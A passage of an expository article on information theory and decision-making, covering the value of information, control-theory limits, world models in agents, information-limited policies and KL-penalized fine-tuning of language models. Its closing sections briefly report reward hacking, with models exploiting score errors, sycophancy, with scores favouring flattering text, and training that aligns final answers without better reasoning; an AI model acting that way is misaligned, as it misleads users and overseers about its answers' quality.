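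The Soviet physicist Ruslan Stratonovich asked how much a given number of bits can increase reward if an agent may choose what to observe. He defined the value of λ bits as the highest expected reward the agent can get when the mutual information is at most λ, as *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) explains. For an agent that may walk away from the tiger, 0.39 bit can add at most about 3.9 to the expected reward. A camera that works 39% of the time comes very close to this limit, while one listen provides the same number of bits and adds nothing.

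### When free information does harm

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. The proof assumes that the observation is free and that a reward depends only on the action and the world state. Somebody who hears the result of a match before watching the recording may enjoy the recording less, a loss the proof leaves out. Fox's assumption that preferences never concern the agent's own memory excludes such cases. Time and money spent on an observation are easier to handle, because the agent can subtract them from the observation's value, as it subtracts 2 for the two listens.

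Good also assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' theorem. Suppose an agent reacts too strongly and raises its belief to 0.99 after one sound. It will open a door, with an expected reward of −6.5, when it could have walked away with a reward of 0. If it can foresee this mistake, it should refuse to listen. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's theorem to agents that update on uncertain evidence by Jeffrey's rule.

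Even a perfect Bayesian is guaranteed to gain from information only by its own estimate. In one argument, Hosiasson assumed that a gambler's probabilities match the real frequencies, and showed that more evidence never reduces what the gambler actually wins. In another, she dropped that assumption and could show this only for what the gambler expects to win. Suppose the agent in front of the doors believes that its hearing is right 85% of the time, but the true figure is 65%. It expects two listens to be worth 4.975, but they lead to an average reward of 10 × 0.4225 − 100 × 0.1225 = −8.025, before the cost of listening.

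*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem can also fail for agents with imprecise probabilities. Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin that has already been tossed, winning 3 if it landed heads and losing 1 if it landed tails. The bet has an expected reward of 1. Before deciding, the agent may learn whether the coin "matches" an unrelated statement, which means that the coin landed heads and the statement is true, or it landed tails and the statement is false. The agent has no idea whether the statement is true, so it gives it a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. If it learns that they match, its probability for heads becomes the same as for the statement, anywhere from 0 to 1. If it learns that they don't match, its probability for heads also ranges from 0 to 1. An agent that judges bets by the worst case will then refuse this one whatever it learns, and so lose the expected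 reward of 1 that it would have had without the free information.

The agent could avoid this loss by committing in advance to take the bet whatever it learned. Li and Zhou (2015) prove in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences* that Blackwell's ranking still holds for a wide class of agents that dislike uncertainty, if those agents can commit to a plan. Without commitment, the value of an observation depends on how the agent expects its later self to choose.

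Information can also do harm when other people react to it. Suppose two neighbours have 100 each, and a storm will destroy everything one of them owns, with each equally likely to be the victim. If their utility is the square root of their money, both gain by agreeing to share what is left, which gives each a utility of √50, or about 7.1. If a reliable forecast tells them both who the victim will be before they agree, the lucky neighbour has no reason to share. One then has a utility of √100 = 10 and the other 0, an average of 5, so beforehand both would prefer not to hear the forecast. Good's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the same actions remain available after the observation, and the forecast has removed the option of sharing.

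## How much a successful controller has to know

The calculations so far show how much reward an observation can add. One can also work backwards from an agent's success to how much it must have known. This question comes from cybernetics and control theory, where researchers usually call the agent a controller or a regulator. Its task is to keep something steady, such as the temperature of a room or the course of a ship.

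### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on what a regulator can do with a given range of responses. Suppose a robot has to stay in corner A of a square room with corners A, B, C and D. Someone pushes it between zero and three corners along, and it may then walk up to three corners further in the same direction. The table shows where it ends up:

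| Push | Robot stays put | Walks 1 corner | Walks 2 corners | Walks 3 corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C | D |
| 1 corner | B | C | D | A |
| 2 corners | C | D | A | B |
| 3 corners | D | A | B | C |

No corner appears twice in the same column, so a robot that responds the same way to two different pushes ends up in two different corners. With all four responses, the robot can always get back to A. If it can only stay put or walk one corner, it can at best limit where it ends up to two corners, such as B after the two smaller pushes and D after the two larger ones. In general, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, which is known as Ashby's law of requisite variety.

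The robot also has to match its response to the push, and this takes information. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and Z the outcome. For any table without repeats in a column,

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(D; R).

Given the response, the disturbance and the outcome determine each other, so H(Z ∣ R) = H(D ∣ R) = H(D) − I(D; R). The entropy H(Z) cannot be smaller than H(Z ∣ R). If all four pushes are equally likely, H(D) is 2 bits, so a robot that always returns to A must have 2 bits of information about the push. A robot that has all four responses but cannot feel the push is equally likely to end up in any corner, whatever it does.

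The law does not apply when one response leads to the same outcome after several different disturbances. If the floor sloped down to corner A, the robot could release its brakes after every push and roll back without sensing anything.

### The theorem of Touchette and Lloyd

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a theorem that covers both kinds of response. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, describe work of this kind as a revival of Ashby's early efforts. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the state of the controller, which determines its action. The theorem is

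H(X) − H(X′) ≤ Δ₀ + I(X; C).

The left-hand side is how much the controller reduces the entropy of the system. This entropy is the uncertainty of an observer who does not see C, so a controller that moves the system at random does not reduce it by remembering what it did. Δ₀ is the largest reduction that any single action could achieve without sensing, and I(X; C) is the information the controller has about the system when it acts. Each bit the controller senses can therefore remove at most one more bit of entropy.

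Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), give a short proof:

1. Once the controller is in state c, it applies one fixed action to a system whose state has the probabilities Pr(X ∣ c). By the definition of Δ₀, this action cannot reduce the entropy by more than Δ₀, so H(X′ ∣ c) ≥ H(X ∣ c) − Δ₀.
2. Averaging over all c gives H(X′ ∣ C) ≥ H(X ∣ C) − Δ₀.
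3. An outsider who does not know C is at least as uncertain as one who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X ∣ C) − Δ₀. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X ∣ C) = I(X; C).

The main example is a single bit. Suppose a light is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either leave the switch alone or flip it. Neither action reduces the entropy if the controller does not know the state of the light, so Δ₀ = 0. A controller with a perfect sensor has 1 bit of information and can remove the whole bit of entropy by flipping the switch only when the light is on. If the sensor is right 85% of the time, like the hearing of the agent in the tiger problem, it provides 0.39 bit. The light then ends up off 85% of the time, so the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.61 bit, a reduction equal to the information the sensor provides. By contrast, Δ₀ = 1 for the electromagnet that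 always turned a hidden coin heads up.

The controller does not always benefit fully from its information. If the light is on 90% of the time, its entropy is only 0.47 bit, and the same sensor provides 0.15 bit. A controller that follows the sensor leaves the light off 85% of the time, which raises the entropy to 0.61 bit. It would do better to flip the switch every time, which keeps the entropy at 0.47 bit without using the sensor.

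In other cases a better rule for acting recovers the loss. Suppose a robot's distance from a painted line has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and its sensor has an independent error of the same size, both normally distributed. The sensor provides 0.5 bit of information about the distance. If the robot moves by the full sensor reading, the sensor's error becomes its new distance from the line, so the standard deviation is still 10 cm. If it moves by half the reading, which is the Bayesian estimate of its distance from the line, the standard deviation falls to 7.1 cm, a reduction of 0.5 bit.

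The 2004 paper makes explicit that Δ₀ is the largest reduction from any starting distribution, not just from the actual one. Suppose a ball is in one of four trays, each with probability 1/4. One lever tips trays 1 and 2 into a cup, and another tips trays 3 and 4 into it. Without sensing, either lever reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that senses which pair of trays holds the ball has 1 bit of information and can always get the ball into the cup, which reduces the entropy by 2 bits. This is more than the sum of the 0.5-bit reduction without sensing and the 1 bit of information. The theorem still holds because the first lever reduces the entropy by 1 bit when the ball is equally likely to be in tray 1 or tray 2, so Δ₀ is at least 1.

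Low entropy doesn't guarantee success, since a light that is always on has no entropy even if the goal is to keep it off. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to other measures of cost.

### The data-rate theorem

Many systems become less predictable if nobody controls them. A balanced broom that leans slightly will soon lean further, so its controller needs a steady supply of new information. Around 2000, several groups of control theorists worked out how much. Suppose the error in a linear system is multiplied by a at each step and the controller can add any correction u:

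xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ.

The controller learns about x only through a channel that carries R bits per step without errors. It can keep the system stable only if R > log₂|a|, a result known as the data-rate theorem. If the system has several directions with different growth factors, R must exceed the sum of log₂|a| over all factors with |a| > 1.

A system that triples its error at each step therefore needs more than log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits per step. To see why, suppose the controller knows that the error is in an interval of length L.

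1. After one step, the interval has length 3L.
2. A message of R bits can distinguish 2ᴿ cases, so it can at best divide the interval into 2ᴿ equal parts and show which part contains the error.
3. The controller can move that part to zero, but its correction shifts the interval without shrinking it. The remaining uncertainty is 3L/2ᴿ.

With 1 bit per step, the interval grows by half each time and is 58 times as long after ten steps. With 2 bits, it shrinks by a quarter each time. The rate need not be a whole number of bits per step. For example, 8 bits every five steps, or 1.6 bits per step, is just enough, because 8 bits can distinguish 256 cases and the error grows by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 over five steps.

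If errors triple in one direction and double in another, the region of uncertainty grows sixfold, and the controller needs more than 2.585 bits per step. A third direction in which errors halve on their own does not lower this requirement, because knowing more about that direction does not make up for uncertainty in the other two.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives nearly the same condition. Without sensing, every action lets the entropy rise by 1.585 bits, so Δ₀ = −1.585, and the controller needs at least 1.585 bits of information per step to keep the entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd apply the theorem to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow on average. In a simulation of one such system, they switched on a controller after 50 steps, and it held the system near a chosen point. When they switched it off 100 steps later, the chaotic motion returned immediately.

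These results assume that the channel makes no mistakes. Anant Sahai and Sanjoy Mitter later showed that a noisy channel can have more than enough capacity in Shannon's sense and still fail to keep the average squared error within bounds. Shannon's codes may take a long time to correct a mistake, while the error in the system keeps growing.

### The good regulator theorem

The limits above concern information about the present state. A controller tracking an error that triples must also allow for the tripling. The data-rate theorem excludes this knowledge from the information it measures because it assumes the system's rules are known. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to show that a successful regulator must contain a model of what it regulates.

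In Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, the system's state S follows a fixed probability distribution, the regulator responds to it with R, and the two together determine the outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as possible. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way.

To prove this, suppose that a regulator responds to a state s sometimes with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that the two lead to different outcomes. If it used the response with the more probable outcome more often, the outcome probabilities would become more unequal and H(Z) would fall, so the regulator was not optimal. If r₁ and r₂ lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them without changing H(Z). After it has done this for every state, its response is a function of the state. Conant and Ashby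 call such a regulator a model because its responses are the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

This is a very weak sense of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the function can be constant. The robot on the sloping floor is an optimal regulator by this definition, but it releases its brakes after every push, so its response does not vary with the push. Conant and Ashby also admit that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, and call them "unnecessarily complex". The regulator can also respond directly to S, so it never has to infer the state from incomplete evidence. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as very unlikely to hold in real settings. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth writes that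 Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen in mathematics.

Wentworth's repair changes the order of events. The regulator first observes data about the system and stores something in memory. Only then does it find out which game it is playing, meaning which outcomes it should aim for. It must choose its response from its memory and the game alone. Suppose that its memory is as small as possible without any loss of performance, and that the games are varied enough for any two different beliefs to call for different responses in at least one of them. The memory must then match the Bayesian belief exactly:

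- If two sets of data lead to the same belief, the same responses are best in every game, so the smallest memory does not distinguish them.
- If they lead to different beliefs, there is a game in which the best responses differ, so the memory has to distinguish them.

For example, suppose the agent in front of the doors listens several times and may also walk away. With the usual rewards, it needs only three memory states: open the left door, open the right door, or walk away. It should open the right door whether it has heard two sounds from the left (a belief of 0.970) or four (0.999). Now suppose the penalty for opening the tiger's door may turn out to be 1,000 instead of 100. At 1,000, the agent must be more than 99% sure before it opens a door, so it should walk away after two sounds and open the right door after four. Its memory therefore has to distinguish the two cases. As further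 games become possible, it has to distinguish more beliefs.

This result is much stronger than the original, but it requires the regulator to be optimal and to have no spare memory, and real systems rarely meet either condition. The regulator's model is a belief about the system's state. The rules it uses to form that belief may be built into its design rather than stored in its memory.

Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having a model, although the model may be trivial. This model is part of how the observer chooses to describe the system, so the theorem implies little about what is inside the regulator.

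### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ask whether an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned how its environment works. By a world model they mean an estimate of the rule p(Wₜ₊₁ ∣ Wₜ, Aₜ), with a known limit on its error. They make the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change.
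- The agent accepts goals that consist of steps in a set order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It also accepts either-or combinations of such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They call δ the failure rate.
- The agent does not choose at random.

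The proof shows how to calculate the rule p from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.3 whenever a robot pushes it. Someone who does not know this number asks the robot to push the door ten times and to aim for the door opening either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first action, such as turning left or right, shows which outcome it is aiming for.

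The chance that the door opens at most twice in ten pushes is 0.383, and the chance that it opens at most three times is 0.650. An optimal robot will choose "more than r" for r = 2 and "at most r" for r = 3. It switches at r = 3 because that is the median number of openings, and dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.3 for the chance that a single push opens the door. A less reliable robot may switch at a slightly wrong value of r. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could choose "at most r" for r = 2, because 0.383 is more than 60% of 0.617, the chance of more than two openings, but it could not do so for r = 1. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole rule.

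If p is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.07. Raising the failure rate to 90% increases this bound to 0.20, but at the same failure rate, goals of depth 10,001 reduce it to 0.02. An agent that often fails must therefore still have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, because the error can be large relative to p. For p = 0.001, depth 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the error can be nearly five times p, so the agent may know almost nothing about accidents that happen once in a thousand attempts.

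Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that it must reach immediately after its first action, its choices place no limits on the value of any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, an agent choosing between two doors would push the first whether their chances of opening were 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.5 and 0.4.

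A simplified version of the method was tested in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could achieve deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about the failure rate. Even so, the average error of the recovered model was low. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4%. This suggests that good average performance may be enough, although the environments were tiny compared with those where people would want to use the method.

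### What "contains" means

The paper appeared in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*. Both titles are easy to misread. The theorem shows that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities, so anyone who can query the policy with enough goals can calculate them. A tide table contains information about the moon's orbit in the same sense. Ngo's imaginary table of best actions would also contain a world model in this sense if it covered enough goals. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, or support any deeper claim about what the agent knows.

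Earlier results showed that, given suitable assumptions, one can describe a person's choices by a set of beliefs and a utility, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues recover the actual rules of the environment. They can do this because the agent's success depends on those rules. No training method can therefore produce an agent that succeeds at long and varied tasks without also giving it this information, and learning to succeed at such tasks is at least as hard as learning the rules. They suggest that people could extract these rules from a capable agent and use them to check whether its plans are safe. Nobody has yet shown that this is practical in a large environment.

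Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two options in an either-or goal achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, though its choices reveal nothing about its environment.

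Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose an optimal robot can achieve its goal either by having the sticky door open on one push or by having it stay shut on several pushes in a row. It chooses three failures over one success, since 0.7³ = 0.343 is more than 0.3, but one success over four failures, since 0.7⁴ = 0.240 is less than 0.3. These two choices alone imply that the door opens with a probability between 0.276 and 0.318. With such goals, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

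The theorem holds even for an agent that cannot tell any of its states apart, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. The goals have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can move at random until it has made the required number of attempts. It needs to know the transition probability only to choose between the two halves of the goal. The goals refer to hidden states, so the agent may succeed without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden rules. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. By the data processing inequality, an agent whose observations are always the same cannot have learned the probabilities from them, so its knowledge of them must have come from its design or from feedback during training.

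## Choosing actions when information processing is limited

Ashby's robot needed 2 bits of information about each push to get back to its corner every time. If the link between its sensors and its motors carries fewer than 2 bits per push, the robot will sometimes fail. Its designer then wants the policy that earns the most reward for a given number of bits. To find it, we can treat the policy as a communication channel that takes in a state and puts out an action. The number of bits the policy uses is the mutual information I(W; A) between the state W and the action A. For now, we assume that the agent can see the whole state.

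### Rate-distortion theory

Shannon studied the same trade-off for signals. Someone who compresses a photograph can save space by accepting small errors. Rate-distortion theory gives the smallest number of bits that keeps the average error, or distortion, below a chosen limit. That number is the lowest mutual information between the original and the copy, among all ways of copying that meet the limit. Fox applies the theory to agents by replacing the original with the observation, the copy with the action, and the distortion with the expected future cost.

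Suppose a sorting machine receives parcels for four towns, in random order and equally often. Each town has its own chute, and the machine earns a reward of 1 for a parcel in the correct chute and 0 otherwise. If it ignores the labels, it uses 0 bits of information and earns 0.25 on average. If it always reads them correctly, it uses 2 bits and earns 1. The policy that earns 0.8 with the least information picks the correct chute with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.067. The entropy of its choice is 2 bits overall and 1.04 bits once the town is known, so this policy uses 0.96 bits. A machine that can tell only whether a parcel is going north or south, with two towns in each direction, uses 1 bit and earns 0.5.

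A separate one-bit message about each parcel can select only two of the four chutes, so the machine would earn at most 0.5 rather than 0.8. Shannon's theorem applies to long blocks of signals. With 2 bits for every two parcels, the machine can sort one parcel correctly and guess the other, which earns an average of 0.625 per parcel. With longer blocks, the average at 1 bit per parcel approaches 0.81.

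Fox points out that an agent that must act after every observation cannot wait for a block of observations. It can still reach the limit if the noise in its internal channel has the right form. In the sorting machine, a scanner that reads the right town 80% of the time, and otherwise one of the other three at random, would have the right kind of noise.

### The best policy at a given price

Instead of fixing the number of bits, one can put a price on them. The agent then maximises

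E[R(W, A)] − β I(W; A),

where β is the price of one nat. The solution takes three steps:

1. Let π̄ be any set of default probabilities for the actions. The average KL divergence between π(· ∣ w) and π̄, over all states w, is at least I(W; A). The two are equal when π̄(a) is the overall frequency with which the agent takes action a. One can therefore replace I(W; A) with this average and choose π̄ as well as π.
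2. For a fixed π̄, define Z(w) = Σ π̄(a) exp(R(w, a)/β), with the sum over all actions, and π\*(a ∣ w) = π̄(a) exp(R(w, a)/β) / Z(w). Substituting these shows that the expected reward in state w, minus the charge for information, equals β ln Z(w) − β D(π(· ∣ w) ‖ π\*(· ∣ w)).
3. The divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so the best policy is π\*.

Each action's probability is its overall frequency times an exponential of its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one:

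π(a ∣ w) = π̄(a) exp(R(w, a)/β) / Z(w).

The frequencies π̄ and the policy π depend on each other, so the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts with a guess and calculates each from the other in turn. For a single decision, it always converges to the best policy.

For the sorting machine, β = 0.402 makes the correct chute 12 times as probable as each of the others, so the machine chooses it with probability 0.8. This β is equivalent to a penalty of 0.28 per bit. The machine stops at 0.96 bit because using more information would raise the reward by less than the penalty. A learning agent can use the same trade-off to settle for a target that takes fewer bits to learn.

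The penalty for using information can also determine whether an agent uses any. Suppose an agent can see where the tiger is but loses reward for each bit of information it uses, and may walk away for a reward of 0. If the penalty is more than about 10 per bit, the best policy is always to walk away. At any lower penalty, the agent never walks away and opens the safe door more than 99.9% of the time.

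Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun used an analogy with thermodynamics to develop a related theory, in which an agent starts with default probabilities and is penalized for departing from them. In *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, Fox and Tishby (2015) note that the formula reduces to softmax, a common rule for choosing actions at random, when π̄ is uniform. When π̄ is instead set to the true frequencies, an action that is seldom useful becomes less probable even in the states where it is best.

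### Sequences of actions

An action also affects which states the agent will meet later and how much information it will need there. Tishby and Polani add up the information that a policy will use from now on and call the total "information-to-go". If action a in state w leads to state w′ and the next action is a′, it satisfies

J(w, a) = E[ln(Pr(w′ ∣ w, a)/p̂(w′)) + ln(π(a′ ∣ w′)/π̄(a′)) + J(w′, a′)],

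where p̂ gives every state the same probability. The logarithm with π and π̄ is the information that the agent uses to choose its next action. The other logarithm measures how far the last action narrowed down the next state, so the total includes information processed by the environment as well as by the agent. The best policy has the same exponential form as before, but with R(w, a) replaced by the expected future reward minus β J(w, a).

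Tishby and Polani calculate it by combining the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with the Bellman equation, which works out the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. Their example is a maze in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. When the penalty on information is high, the agent walks almost at random and takes a long time to arrive. Its route becomes shorter as the penalty falls. As the penalty approaches zero, the agent's policy approaches one that uses the least information among those that are optimal for reward. The calculation converged in their tests, although they did not prove that it always does.

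In most environments, some information about the future is irrelevant to reward, and an agent can do less processing by ignoring it. Tishby and Polani describe a special case, the perfectly adapted environment, in which the probability of each next state rises exponentially with the reward for reaching it. In such an environment, all information about the future is useful, as it is for Kelly's gambler.

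Fox penalizes only the information that the agent itself uses. He treats reading from memory as a kind of observation and writing to memory as a kind of action, so the same method covers agents with memory. If memory and senses have separate limits, the agent can sometimes choose which to use. For example, it can forget the time if there is a clock on the wall, and look again when needed.

### Local optima and periodic policies

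Planning for a limited agent is difficult because the value of remembering something depends on how the agent will act later, and the best way to act depends on what it remembers. As Fox and Tishby put it, an agent cannot use information it has not retained, and there is no point in retaining information it does not use.

Suppose an agent sees a light that is equally likely to be red or green. A minute later, it receives a reward of 1 if it presses the button of the same colour, minus 0.1 for each bit it remembers about the colour. If its memory ignores the light, no rule for pressing buttons can earn more than 0.5 on average, so always pressing red is optimal. If it always presses red, remembering the colour would lower its reward by 0.1 without improving its choice. An algorithm that improves the memory and the button rule one at a time will therefore stay at 0.5, even though remembering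 the colour and pressing the matching button would earn 0.9.

A limited agent may also do best with a policy that changes on a schedule, even if the rules of its world never change. In Fox and Tishby's simplest example, the world has two states that look the same to the agent. One action puts the world in the left state and the other in the right state, and the agent earns 1 whenever the state changes. An agent without memory that follows a fixed policy can do no better than choosing at random, which earns 0.5 on average. If the agent alternates between the two actions, it earns 1 every time.

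An agent that alternates between two actions ignores its observations, but it has to know whether the current step is odd or even, so Fox and Tishby penalise information from the clock as well. Alternating perfectly then uses 1 bit per step. If the penalty is more than 1 per nat, the best policy is to choose at random. Below that, the best policy favours one action on odd steps and the other on even steps. At a penalty of 0.9, the agent takes the favoured action 76% of the time, and at 0.5, 98% of the time. The random policy still satisfies the equations for an optimum when the penalty is below 1, but the algorithm moves away from it after any small disturbance.

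Another example is a robot that carries items from the left end of a corridor to the right. Its actions fail 20% of the time. Its location sensor is right 88% of the time, and the sensor that shows whether it is carrying something is right only 70% of the time. When the penalty for using information is high, the robot acts mostly at random, and the little information it uses comes from its sensors. As the penalty falls, it starts to follow a two-step schedule, and later a four-step one. In the limit, it unloads on schedule even if its sensors indicate that it is in the wrong place or has nothing to unload.

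Both examples concern agents without memory. An agent that keeps an exact Bayesian belief does not need a schedule, because the belief already contains any information a clock would provide. Fox and Tishby conjecture that larger problems could have chaotic solutions, but the longest period in their examples is four.

### G-learning

A penalty on information can also stop a learning agent from relying too much on early evidence. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If nine actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will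 be 1.49 above the true value on average. The agent then has to unlearn these errors.

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, propose G-learning, which adds a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a simple default policy ρ. In terms of rewards, the update is

G(w, a) ← (1 − α) G(w, a) + α [r + γβ ln Σ ρ(a′ ∣ w′) exp(G(w′, a′)/β)],

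where α is the learning rate, r is the reward received, and the sum is over the next actions a′. When β is very large, the logarithmic term becomes the average estimate under the default policy. When β is close to zero, it becomes the highest estimate, as in Q-learning.

The average tends to be too low, because the agent can do better than the default, while the maximum tends to be too high. Some value of β in between would therefore give an unbiased update, but the agent cannot calculate it. Fox and colleagues instead lower β steadily, setting it to 1/(kt) after t steps for some constant k. The agent stays close to the default while it has little evidence and relies more on its own estimates as evidence accumulates. Fox and colleagues also tried linking β to the size of recent errors in the estimates, with similar results.

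Experiments compared G-learning with Q-learning and four other methods on an 8 × 8 grid with walls, where the agent sometimes slid to a neighbouring square after a move. Over 100 runs of 250,000 steps, G-learning did best when the penalty for each step was noisy, as the errors in its estimates shrank faster and it found good policies sooner. Surprisingly, a method that always used the average under the default policy also beat Q-learning at first, before falling behind.

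In another test, the agent walked along a cliff. The penalty was 1 for each step and 5 for a fall, and the agent took a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning led it along the edge, where a random action could send it over. G-learning kept it further away, where a random step does little harm. Near the edge, the agent must avoid stepping towards the drop, which means departing from the default and incurring a penalty for information.

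These results come from small worlds in which the agent can store a separate estimate for every state and action. Fox and colleagues also chose k separately for each task, after five preliminary runs with different values. The chosen values ranged from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, so the right schedule depends heavily on the task. A default policy that makes walking into walls unlikely can also speed up learning, but a mistaken default slows it down.

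### Fine-tuning language models

Developers use a similar penalty when they train language models. They start with a reference model π₀ that has learned to predict text, and adjust it so that its answers earn high scores. The scores often come from a second model, trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The objective is

E[r(x)] − β D(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x) is the score of text x. The derivation used for the sorting machine also applies here and gives

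π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' theorem. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood, and π\* is the posterior. Suppose the reference model gives a rude reply 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time, and the polite reply earns 1 point more reward. With β = 0.577, training multiplies the odds of a polite reply by 5.7, the same factor as one sound in the tiger problem, so the trained model replies politely 39% of the time. With β = 0.2, it replies politely 94% of the time.

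Without the penalty, the optimal model produces only the text or texts with the highest score. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with perfect scores and unlimited exploration. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives another reason for the penalty: a model trained only for reward can exploit errors in the scores.

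The Bayesian interpretation separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. One method is training, and another is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) identifies a case in which the second method gives exactly the target distribution π\*. In this case, the reference model samples a number y uniformly between 0 and 1, and the score r is (n − 1)β ln y plus a constant. Then exp(r/β) and the density of the largest of n such numbers are both proportional to yⁿ⁻¹. For most other scores, the two distributions differ.

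Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins a model, while methods that only reduce the divergence from a target distribution work well. This is good evidence that the divergence matters. However, the choice of reward remains just as important, because the target distribution still depends on it.

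The Bayesian interpretation has limits. A likelihood is normally the probability of an observation, but exp(r/β) is not the probability of any observation. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls it a "pseudo-likelihood". The developer also sets the strength of the "evidence" by choosing β. Training twice on the same scores, with the first result as the new reference model, has the same ideal outcome as halving β, whereas counting the same evidence twice would be a mistake in Bayesian inference. Moreover, π\* gives the probability that the model will produce a text, not the probability that the text is true, and if the scores favour flattery, the "posterior" will make flattering texts more probable.

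Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is little help in choosing β and does not yet explain a finding by Bai and colleagues that average reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence D(π ‖ π₀). The formula implies this relationship if rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, because the ideal model for each β then has an average reward σ√(2D) higher than the reference model's. But Bai and colleagues measured models during training, which need not match the ideal model for any β.

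A real model may never reach π\*, and Fan does not claim that practical algorithms do. Fan shows that ordinary supervised training on texts from the reference model can approximate π\* if each text is weighted by exp(r/β). In experiments on Qwen3 language models, this worked about as well as standard methods. The method requires the reference model to produce enough good texts.

Lowering β can make the problem worse. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, the ideal model at very low β gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the reference model. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that cannot represent this distribution will tend to repeat a few right answers, so the penalty no longer preserves variety. A high β also has drawbacks. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty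 preserves variety if the reference model is already capable, but lowers accuracy on the training tasks and can prevent a weak model from improving.

The KL penalty also differs from a penalty on mutual information because it applies only to changes from the reference model. The reference model already responds to the user's question, so a model that copies it may use a great deal of information from the question and have a KL penalty of zero.

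*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes one effect of penalizing changes to a model. Some developers without an answer key reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. If the penalty is added up word by word, changing only the final answer is penalized less than changing the reasoning that leads to it. Training therefore tends to make the final answers agree without improving the reasoning.

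### Bits and computing effort

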